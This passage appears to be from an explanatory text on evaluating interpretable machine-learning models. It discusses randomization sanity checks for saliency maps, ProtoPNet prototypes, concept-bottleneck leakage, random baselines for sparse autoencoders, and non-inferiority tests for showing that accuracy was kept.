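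Writing down expectations before seeing the output also helps. For chili, the researcher could list which ingredients would count as hits and which as failures, and beer would be on one of the two lists. Doshi-Velez, Ge and Kohane did something similar after forming their autism clusters. They predicted that seizures and gut disorders would be correlated in patients at a second hospital, and that psychiatric disorders would be correlated with neither. The records of 496 patients there were consistent with all three predictions. The positive correlation is the most impressive, because a sample of that size could easily miss a weak correlation, and the other two predictions would have seemed correct if it had.

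The judges should be people who didn't build the model and don't know which output came from it. Some of the explanations they see should be fakes, such as a real chili recipe with three ingredients marked at random. If the judges approve of the fakes about as often as the real ones, their approval is weak evidence that the real explanations are good.

They should also see a rival model's output in the same format and with the same number of features. The researcher has to report how the runs were chosen for both models. Kim, Rudin and Shah report in their NeurIPS paper that, before testing the Bayesian Case Model on people, they reran LDA from different starting points until the correct clusters were "visually identifiable". This was generous to LDA, but it means that those sensible-looking topics aren't evidence of how LDA usually performs. In the autism study, Lingren and colleagues set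 aside two other clustering algorithms because their clusters were poorly separated or had "little discernable meaning". That may have been reasonable, but researchers who select output for its meaning can't then treat that meaning as confirmation.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the training with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Kim and colleagues ran the Mind the Gap Model five times, tried between 4 and 16 clusters, and reported the result with the best overall score. Choosing the result with the best score is better than choosing the one that looks best, but a reader would still want to know whether the other runs found the same three recipe features.

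Every training run can learn the same rule even when another rule fits the data equally well. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a master's thesis, describes an experiment with small coloured images in two classes. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule was enough to classify the images perfectly. A neural network learned the corner rule from every random starting point, so retraining with new seeds alone would never have revealed the other rule.

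The thesis's solution was to train the network again with a penalty for relying on the pixels it had used before. The network then learned the rule about the top row. With both sets of pixels penalized, it did no better than guessing, which suggested there was no third rule. Although this experiment used a neural network and post-hoc explanations, the same approach could work for an interpretable model. If every run marks beer, chili powder and tomato, the researcher can remove those three ingredients from the data and see whether the model still finds the chili cluster, and which ingredients it marks instead.

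## Testing whether the explanation matches the model's computation

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a network identifies birds by the branches they usually sit on, and a saliency map for one of its predictions highlights the bird. Most people would approve of this map because the bird is where they would have looked. They would think a correct map was wrong because it highlighted the branch.

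*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is another term for faithfulness. It is difficult to measure directly because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. Control tests instead check for a property that any faithful explanation must have.

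### Randomizing weights and labels

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran the original randomization tests on Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs. The network processes an image in layers, each working on the output of earlier ones. They replaced the weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting from the layers nearest the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. They also randomized single layers and left the rest intact, and ran the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

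The simplest map, the gradient, shows how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Randomizing the model's weights substantially changed this map and the one from GradCAM, which works from a late layer and gives a coarser picture. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which makes the picture cleaner. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

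Two other methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Both roughly multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. A black pixel has a value of zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are, and the map of a white digit on a black background will show the digit even for a random network. In the photographs, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization, so someone judging by eye would have missed the change in the maps. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately if the calculation kept the plus and minus signs.

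In the test with shuffled labels, Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it had memorized more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Later work disputed what a failure means. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld point out that an image of a digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it, and a correct map of the trained network would too. The two maps can therefore match even if the method depends on the network. To avoid this, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on a task where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for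 an untrained one. They still accept that a useful map has to depend on the model. But since the ordinary gradient also passed their version of the test, they doubt that the test can do much to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different problem, which is that a useless map can pass. A common measure of how similar two maps are, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

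(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical maps give a factor of 1, and two maps of unrelated random dots give about 0.005. A method that printed random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which helps to explain why they do so well.

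Binder and colleagues also argue that some maps ought to stay similar after randomization. When a researcher randomizes only the layers near the output, the earlier layers still work. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers can't either, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomized a layer. Randomizing the layer changed the model less than one might expect, so a faithful map should also have changed less.

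They compared the results with those of an occlusion test, which blurs parts of the image and checks whether the prediction worsens most where the map shows high importance. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient on this test, reversing the earlier ranking. Both tests are supposed to measure faithfulness, so at least one of them is a poor guide to which method is better. Randomization seems most useful for rejecting a method, but a failure is convincing evidence against the method only if the whole network is random and a correct map would have to look different.

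Researchers have taken some of these criticisms into account. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a version of the test that averages over noisy copies of each input to make the result more stable. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's shortcomings and uses randomization only as a complementary check. After random numbers replaced the weights in the last three layers of an image classifier, the maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. This is a reason to suspect that the method ignores the model, but it isn't proof, because the earlier layers were intact.

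Other papers still conclude too much from passing the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomization for a classifier built to be interpretable, and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and it may not show even that if the maps are noisy.

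Randomizing weights makes little sense for the Bayesian Case Model, because its prototypes and subspaces are part of what it learns. It would be more informative to shuffle each ingredient separately across the recipes, so that avocado is as common as before but no longer tends to appear with salsa, and then run the model again. If the model still marks a feature in the same way, that feature is common everywhere and has little to do with the grouping. The model would probably still mark the blank edges of the digit images, but it should no longer mark beer in the chili cluster.

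### Prototypes in an image classifier

The Bayesian Case Model compares features that a person can read, such as colours or ingredients. ProtoPNet applies prototypes to photographs, where the comparison is harder to follow. Each prototype is a small part of a training image, such as the head of a sparrow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) developed ProtoPNet to identify 200 species of bird. In *This Looks Like That*, they describe it as very closely related to the Bayesian Case Model. Cynthia Rudin worked on both models.

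The network first converts a photograph, 224 pixels square, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, that summarize what the network has computed for that part of the picture. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has ten of them. For every prototype and every cell, the network calculates the squared distance d² between the two lists and turns it into a similarity score:

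similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

For each prototype, the network keeps the highest score among the 49 cells, which measures how strongly that part is present anywhere in the image. Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for similarity to a typical head of the species and 4.4 for similarity to a typical wing.

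At first the prototypes are lists of numbers with no associated pictures. Training draws each image towards at least one prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so they can display it as a piece of a real photograph. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this step, called projection, won't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the network scored the top species far enough above the second.

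To show where a prototype matches a new image, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and displays it as a heat map. A rectangle marks the region with the highest values. The resulting explanation is, for example, that the bird is a woodpecker because its head looks like the head in the prototype.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with post-hoc methods, correctly noting that the network uses its similarity scores to classify the image. But the reader also assumes that two patches with a high score look alike and that the score came from the patch inside the rectangle, and the design does not guarantee either.

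Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether a high similarity score means that two patches look alike. They trained three ProtoPNets on the same bird photographs and chose test images in which a prototype, such as a head, matched a sensible part of the image. They then searched for small pixel changes that would move the match somewhere absurd. No pixel could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received before the change. The network still classified all the altered images correctly.

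Carefully chosen noise is known to fool neural networks, so this result provides little evidence about ordinary photographs. The explanation was accurate in a narrow sense, since the network had computed a high similarity between the head and the stomach. The experiment shows that image parts the network scores as similar may not be similar in the sense a reader would assume.

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying because it tests a problem that could easily arise by accident when a researcher collects photographs from several sources. They applied heavy JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint traces, to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. When test images of those species were also compressed, the networks found strong matches between prototypes and sensible parts of the bird. The match scores dropped sharply on the uncompressed versions,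 which look nearly the same to a person. Accuracy fell as well, which suggests that the networks were using the compression traces to recognize the species.

Someone reading the explanation would have seen a rectangle around a head, beside a picture of a similar head, and concluded that the head's shape or colour mattered. The display cannot show that the compression mattered. With birds we might notice that something is wrong, but Hoffmann and colleagues worry about medical images, where doctors may hope to learn about a disease from the patterns the network has found. Training on deliberately altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

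The rectangle can also misrepresent which parts of the photograph affected a cell. Enlarging the grid to fit the photograph matches each cell to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. But the layers before the grid combine information from a much wider area, so a cell over the head may also depend on the wing or the background. As mentioned earlier, Xu-Darme and colleagues found such displays faulty.

A researcher can measure this by changing the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that assign importance to features, describes a test that starts from a blurred photograph and restores its parts in order of their supposed importance. If the order is right, the prediction should recover quickly. For ProtoPNet, the researcher could restore only the pixels in the rectangle and check whether the prototype's similarity score returns. If the score returns only when the whole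 bird is restored, the rectangle is too small, even if it fits the head.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions with named properties instead of examples. One part of the model takes a photograph and predicts a list of concepts, such as whether a dish is sweet or contains fruit. A second part predicts the label from those concepts. Since the label is supposed to depend only on the concepts, the list looks like a complete explanation.

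*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of the already trained first part. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing a weighted sum of their errors.

The explanation can fail because the first part usually outputs a score instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a model has to distinguish crepes from tarts, and its only concept is "sweet", which is useless for this task because every dish in the data is sweet. If the first part gives every crepe a score of 0.90 and every tart a score of 0.95, the second part can still tell them apart perfectly. A reader would take both scores to mean "sweet", and the concept predictions are all correct. Researchers call this leakage, because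 the scores carry information about the label that the concept itself doesn't contain.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage like this doesn't lower accuracy, so the usual measurements won't reveal it. It also causes trouble if a user corrects a concept by hand. Changing "young" from yes to no would also erase the information about the team, and the prediction might change for a reason unrelated to age.

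The simplest check is to give the second part only concepts that are irrelevant to the label. It should then do no better than guessing, so any accuracy above that comes from leakage. To test all the concepts, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* ranks them from the least to the most correlated with the label and adds them to a set in that order. As the set grows, it compares how well the predicted concepts and the true ones predict the label. The leakage score counts only the cases in which the predicted concepts do better, and is zero if there are none.

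Another approach measures information directly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case in which

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Y is the label, C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, and I is mutual information. With equal numbers of crepes and tarts, the true value of "sweet" carries 0 bits of information about the label and the model's score carries 1 bit, the most possible. Leakage can also occur between concepts, if the score for one contains information about another that their true values don't share.

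Mutual information is difficult to estimate from a limited sample. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested such a measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure followed the trends they expected, but its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore come from the estimator rather than from a difference in leakage.

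*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, from a single training run of each:

| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has the best leakage score, near zero, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. No information needs to leak through the concepts if the model doesn't use them for the prediction. A low leakage score is good evidence only if the researcher has also checked that the prediction depends on the concepts.

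The most direct remedy is to round each concept score to yes or no before passing it on. Scores of 0.90 and 0.95 then both become yes, and the crepes and tarts are indistinguishable again. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models of this kind. Leakage is still possible, since a jointly trained model could learn to label some tarts "not sweet" as a signal, but a researcher can count those labels as concept errors.

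Removing leakage can reduce accuracy, because leakage often makes up for a poor list of concepts. A model whose only concept is "sweet", for example, cannot distinguish crepes from tarts without leakage, so rounding its concept scores will lower its accuracy. Designers have therefore looked for ways to let models use more information. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck* warns that these longer representations may leak more, as they did in the table. Other models add a side path from the image to the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage* notes that restricting such models to their concepts can make their predictions substantially worse. When that happens, much of the prediction came from outside the concepts that a user would read as the explanation.

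### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a post-hoc method for explaining language models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents a token by a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list, x, as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction (a list of the same length as x), zⱼ is the strength of that feature for the current token, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers then look at the passages where a feature is active and try to describe what they have in common, such as references to deadlines. Because there are tens of thousands of features, another language model usually writes the descriptions and checks how well they predict where each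 feature is active.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether high scores on this check are evidence that the autoencoder has found what the language model learned. It trained autoencoders on language models that lacked some or all of their trained weights, using the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to about 7 billion weights. One version had random numbers in place of all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another had the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model, but random values for all other weights. A third was the model before training began.

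They also ran a control in which the score should drop sharply. In the trained model, they replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in the smaller models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

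A random network can score well because it still preserves information about its input. A rare word such as "serendipitous" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random layers turn that list into other numbers that still depend on the word. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active on that word, and "the word serendipitous" would be a correct description of it. The control removes this regularity, so its score falls sharply.

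The descriptions may therefore be true of the random network, unlike a saliency map that ignores the network. But a high score does not show that the network has learned concepts. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature, they found a difference between the trained and random models that the average scores had not shown. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, features in later layers still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. This is only a rough measure of abstraction, since the noise control also had a wide spread.

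Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the directions dⱼ at random values. In another they fixed the weights that determine which tokens activate each feature, apart from a threshold. In a third, which they call "soft-frozen", the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points. They compared each version with a fully trained autoencoder on language models including Gemma-2-2B, where the autoencoder had 73,728 features.

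The table shows how well each version reconstructed the activations and how well researchers could use its features to edit one fact about a city, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The two columns come from different types of autoencoder.

| Version | Reconstruction | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
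| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Activation weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen version. It scored 0.88 for the interpretability of its features, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. This version lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which allows a lot of learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The weights that determine when a feature is active are also learned, so it is misleading to think of the result as random.

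The stricter versions did clearly worse than full training at reconstruction and editing, so those two measures reflect some learning. They came much closer to it when the task was to identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single feature. At one setting, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as full training. With so many features to choose from, one is likely to match the concept by chance.

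Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of them found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well using the wrong features, although how often this happens depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The artificial features were independent of one another, which real ones probably aren't.

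Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. Their results and Heap's both support reporting how much better features score for interpretability than features from a random baseline, instead of reporting only a raw score such as 0.90.

### What passing a control test shows

An explanation that passes a well-designed control test depends on the model, or on what the model learned from the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand.

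For example, Binder and colleagues cite evidence that integrated gradients passes the weight-randomizing test if the comparison keeps the signs of the values. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment that tested it on eleven people. They saw explanations for pairs of networks and had to say which network was more accurate. One network in each pair was accurate, and the other had been damaged by randomizing some of its weights. Participants saw some examples that only the accurate network got right and some that only the damaged one got right, so they couldn't decide by counting correct answers.

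Participants using integrated gradients did no better than chance, either with networks that judged the sentiment of sentences or with networks that classified photographs. They did better with a method that shows how groups of words or pixels combine. The sample was small, at eleven people, but the result shows why a control test can't replace an experiment on understanding. A computer can detect that two explanations differ even when the people reading them can't tell which one came from the damaged network.

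## Measuring whether accuracy has been kept

To show that an interpretable model has kept its accuracy, a researcher chooses a comparison model, a score, and the largest acceptable loss in that score. Each choice can change the result. *Performance retention* means that the interpretable model is worse than a stated comparison model by at most a stated margin. Kim's two clustering papers name their comparison models and scores, but neither sets a margin.

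### The Bayesian Case Model and LDA

The Bayesian Case Model sorts items without using labels, so it makes no predictions that a researcher could mark right or wrong. In their NeurIPS paper, Kim, Rudin and Shah therefore passed the clusters to a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns from labels. To tell two digits apart, this classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a cutoff. Training sets the weights so that the boundary between the two digits is as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Several such classifiers together can distinguish all ten digits.

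This classifier received only ten numbers for each image, which showed how much of the image belonged to each of the ten clusters. If one cluster mixes fours with nines, the numbers will be similar for both digits and the classifier will confuse them. Its accuracy on new images therefore reflects how well the clusters match the digits. In a report published by NeurIPS, a referee could not tell what the classifier was for or what it was classifying, and Kim and her co-authors promised a fuller description.

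They did the same with LDA. They drew samples of 10 to 70 images of each digit, and of 100 to 450 posts from each class of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. The posts probably came from only four of the twenty newsgroups, because they used four clusters for the posts, and a plot in the earlier technical report by Kim and colleagues goes up to 1,800 posts, which is four times 450.

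With 70 images per digit, the Bayesian Case Model's accuracy was 0.77 ± 0.03, while LDA's on the full digit dataset was 0.76 ± 0.017. Kim and her co-authors call these results comparable. They also plot accuracy against sample size and say that the Bayesian Case Model improved on LDA in that comparison.

The two printed figures come from different amounts of data, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the model. They suggest that the Bayesian Case Model can do well with few images, but they don't show which model would be more accurate on the full dataset. Going by the labels in the technical report, the ± figures are standard deviations, which describe how much accuracy varied between repetitions, and not 95% intervals.

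LDA reached 0.68 on the full newsgroup collection, matching a figure other researchers had published. This is a useful check because a badly run baseline makes any new model look good.

The starting point is more of a concern. Both programs began with half of the cluster labels wrong and randomly mixed. If the other half were right, both models had information that wouldn't be available for unlabelled recipes. This doesn't obviously favour either model, but 77% may overstate what either would achieve without that information.

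Kim and her co-authors also used a score that needs no extra classifier. They gave every item the label of its cluster's prototype and counted how often that label was correct. This tests the explanation more directly, because a reader who sees a seven as the prototype will assume that the cluster contains sevens. The support vector machine could learn that a cluster with a seven as its prototype mostly contains nines, which would hide the fact that the prototype is misleading. Kim and her co-authors say they could not compute this score for LDA, which has no prototypes, but they could have used the most probable item under each topic.

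### What the comparison model decides

Comparing the Bayesian Case Model with LDA supports only the claim that adding prototypes and subspaces to a mixture model did not make its clusters less useful for predicting labels on two datasets. A version of the Bayesian Case Model with every feature switched off would have been an even closer comparison, because only the explanations would differ.

The comparison does not show that 77% is a good score for reading digits. Programs designed for that purpose were getting well over 90% right long before 2014, though usually with more training images. A post office sorting mail would need to compare the Bayesian Case Model with one of those programs, and the model would be much less accurate. Kim and her co-authors did not claim otherwise, but a reader could easily take "preserves accuracy" to mean that nothing better was available. Researchers disagree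 about how much less accurate interpretable models are than the best models of any kind.

Another referee wanted a comparison with sparse non-negative matrix factorization, which also describes each item as a combination of a few parts. This would help someone who has already decided on an interpretable model and is choosing between the two. For a hospital that wants to replace an existing system, the natural comparison is with that system, even if it is neither the best available nor similar to the new one.

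### Mutual information and the number of clusters

Kim and colleagues evaluated the Mind the Gap Model by calculating the mutual information between its clusters and known labels. If p(c, y) is the share of items that are in cluster c and have label y, and p(c) and p(y) are the overall shares of that cluster and that label, then

I(C; Y) = Σ p(c, y) log [p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y))],

where the sum runs over every pair of cluster and label. The result is zero if the clusters are unrelated to the labels.

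Suppose a collection has 50 chili recipes and 50 punch recipes. A model forms two clusters, one with 45 chilis and 5 punches and the other with 5 chilis and 45 punches. With logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. The model has put 90 of the 100 recipes in the right cluster, so a score of 0.53 doesn't mean that 53% of the recipes are clustered correctly.

*A Unified Probabilistic Model for Global and Local Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Guan, Dy and Jordan, 2011) normalizes the score to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by √(H(C)H(Y)). H(C) and H(Y) are entropies, which measure how uncertain we are about a random item's cluster and label. Both are 1 bit in the recipe example, so its score stays at 0.53.

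The table gives the main scores for the Mind the Gap Model and the methods compared with it, with the number of clusters in parentheses. K-means, the simplest method, assigns each item to the nearest of several averages and then recalculates the averages. The global version of Guan and colleagues' model selects one list of features for all clusters, while the local version selects a list for each cluster. Co-clustering groups the items and the features together.

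| Method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Mind the Gap Model | 0.53 (13) | 0.59 (13) |
| K-means | 0.45 (13) | 0.46 (4) |
| Global feature selection | 0.258 (13) | 0.627 (16) |
| Local feature selection | 0.354 (11) | 0.569 (12) |
| Co-clustering | 0.364 (10) | 0.547 (4) |

The Mind the Gap Model has the best score for digits and the second best for faces. But the methods formed different numbers of clusters, which affects the highest score each can reach. The face data are 640 photographs of 20 people, 32 of each. If the labels are the 20 people, a method with four clusters can score at most 0.68, because it has to put several people in the same cluster. With 13 clusters the limit is about 0.93. K-means, with four clusters, therefore reached about 68% of its maximum, and the Mind the Gap Model, with 13, reached about 64%.

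Adding clusters can also raise the score without making the result more useful. A program that put each of the 640 photographs in its own cluster would group nothing, but its normalized score would be 0.68, higher than any score for faces in the table.

The labels may not be the 20 people. Guan and colleagues say they set the number of clusters for co-clustering to the number of classes, and they used four for the faces. The labels may have been something with four values, such as the direction the person was facing. Co-clustering's four clusters could then reach a perfect score of 1, while the Mind the Gap Model's 13 could reach only about 0.74, so the Mind the Gap Model would be at a disadvantage instead.

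Only the first two rows of the table come from new experiments. Kim and colleagues copied the rest from the 2011 paper, which had prepared the data differently. Guan and colleagues rescaled every pixel to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, whereas Kim and colleagues turned every pixel fully on or off. A referee of Kim and colleagues' paper worried that using two-valued pixels would be unfair to methods that don't need them. Copying the older scores avoids that unfairness, but a higher score could then come from either the model or the way the images were prepared.

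Preparation seems to have affected the digit scores, because k-means scored 0.45, well above the 0.364 of the best method from the earlier paper, even though that paper's methods are more sophisticated. The most reliable comparison for digits is 0.53 against 0.45, since the same team ran both methods with the same number of clusters and presumably on the same images. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they normalized their own scores. If they didn't, the scores they copied are on a different scale and the comparison with them means little.

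### Why "no significant difference" is not "no loss"

Suppose an interpretable model gets 77% of 1,000 test items right, and a comparison model gets 76% of a different 1,000 right. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.77 × 0.23/1000 + 0.76 × 0.24/1000) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about −2.7 to +4.7 points for the interpretable model's advantage.

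The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But it also includes a loss of 2.5 points, so the result doesn't show that no accuracy was lost, though researchers often conclude this from such results. With only 100 items per model, the interval would run from about −11 to +13, and the difference would still not be significant. If "no significant difference" counted as success, using a very small test set would be the easiest way to achieve it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that such a result is consistent both with equal performance and with too little data.

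Testing both models on the same items gives a more precise answer. Suppose that on 1,000 shared items, both models are right or both are wrong on 910. On 50 items only the interpretable model is right, and on 40 only the comparison model is. The difference is still 1 point, but the standard error is now

√(50 + 40 − (50 − 40)²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.0095.

The interval is about −0.9 to +2.9 points. It is half as wide as before because most items that are hard for one model are also hard for the other.

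McNemar's test, the usual significance test for comparing two models on the same items, uses only the 90 items on which one model is right and the other wrong. A split of 50 to 40 gives a p-value of about 0.34, so the difference is still not significant. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows that a loss of more than about 1 point is unlikely.

A non-inferiority test turns this into a decision. The researcher fixes a margin Δ, the largest loss that would not matter, before seeing the results. If d is the interpretable model's true accuracy minus the comparison model's, the two hypotheses are

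H₀: d ≤ −Δ, and H₁: d > −Δ.

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the interpretable model is unacceptably worse, and the researcher needs evidence to reject that assumption, whereas an ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) recommends the test for models with practical advantages that accuracy doesn't capture, such as better interpretability.

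The researcher checks whether the lower end of the interval is above −Δ. With a margin of 2 points, the model in the example passes if both models answered the same items, because −0.9 is above −2, but fails if they answered separate samples, because −2.7 is below −2. With a margin of half a point, it fails either way. Failing means that the data don't rule out a loss as large as the margin, which isn't enough to show that the model is worse.

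Equivalence is a stricter claim, which requires the whole interval to lie between −Δ and +Δ. With a margin of 2 points, the results on the shared items don't establish equivalence, because the interpretable model could be up to 2.9 points better. This doesn't matter for performance retention, where a gain is acceptable.

A researcher can work out beforehand how many items the test will need. Hong and colleagues give the approximation

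N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² V / (d₁ + Δ)²,

where d₁ is the difference the researcher expects and V is the variance of the difference on a single item. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates that the researcher will accept, and are 1.64 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin and an 80% chance of passing a good one. If the models are equally accurate and disagree in correctness on 9% of items, V is 0.09. A margin of 2 points then takes about 1,400 shared items, and a margin of 1 point about 5,600. Halving the margin quadruples the cost if the models are equally accurate, which tempts researchers to choose a generous one.

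### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the consequences of errors. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two image classifiers for diseases of the digestive tract, allows a difference of three images in a hundred because a specialist reviews every output. Another hospital might choose a different margin, so the paper sensibly also reports the smallest one at which its data would have supported equivalence.

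*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points because of the size of its test set. With 2,000 items and an accuracy near 95%, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 1 point either way, and the paper concludes that a paired comparison can't show a margin smaller than 2 points. This seems too pessimistic. If the two models disagreed in correctness on only 40 of the 2,000 items, 20 each way, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.6 points, narrow enough for a margin of 1. A margin based on what the data can detect may also be larger than the loss that users would tolerate. The paper acknowledges this by advising users to choose a smaller margin if wrong actions have serious consequences.

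For a rarer or more serious outcome, overall accuracy may be the wrong score. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses AUROC to compare interpretable models with large models pre-trained on tables of data. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. The paper sets the margin at 0.005, partly because this is about a tenth of the effect of target leakage, in which a feature reveals the answer. A comparison at that margin would therefore be uninformative if only one model had access to such a feature.

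### Tuning, seeds and related test items

Researchers usually put more work into their own model than into its rivals. Suppose two methods are equally accurate on average, and the accuracy of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 20 settings of one method and reports the best test score, but runs the other only once, will on average find the first ahead by nearly 1.9 points through luck alone. That could hide almost all of a 2-point loss in accuracy.

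To prevent this, the researcher should give each method the same number of trials and choose the settings on data kept apart from the test items. Effort can easily become unequal, as it did with the Mind the Gap Model. That model was run repeatedly with different numbers of clusters, while most of the methods it was compared with were represented only by scores that someone else had obtained years earlier, though the labels were not used to choose among its runs. For the Bayesian Case Model, Kim, Rudin and Shah varied λ, c and q on the digit data and found that accuracy was not very sensitive to them. This makes it less likely that lucky settings explain the model's results, but LDA also has settings that can affect its accuracy.

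The intervals in the worked example describe two particular trained models, and training again with different random seeds might produce better or worse ones. A researcher who wants to make a claim about the method should train both models several times, using the same data splits for both, and report the difference for each pair of runs. Five runs are common but too few for a strong statistical test, so the cardiovascular paper reports its five only descriptively.

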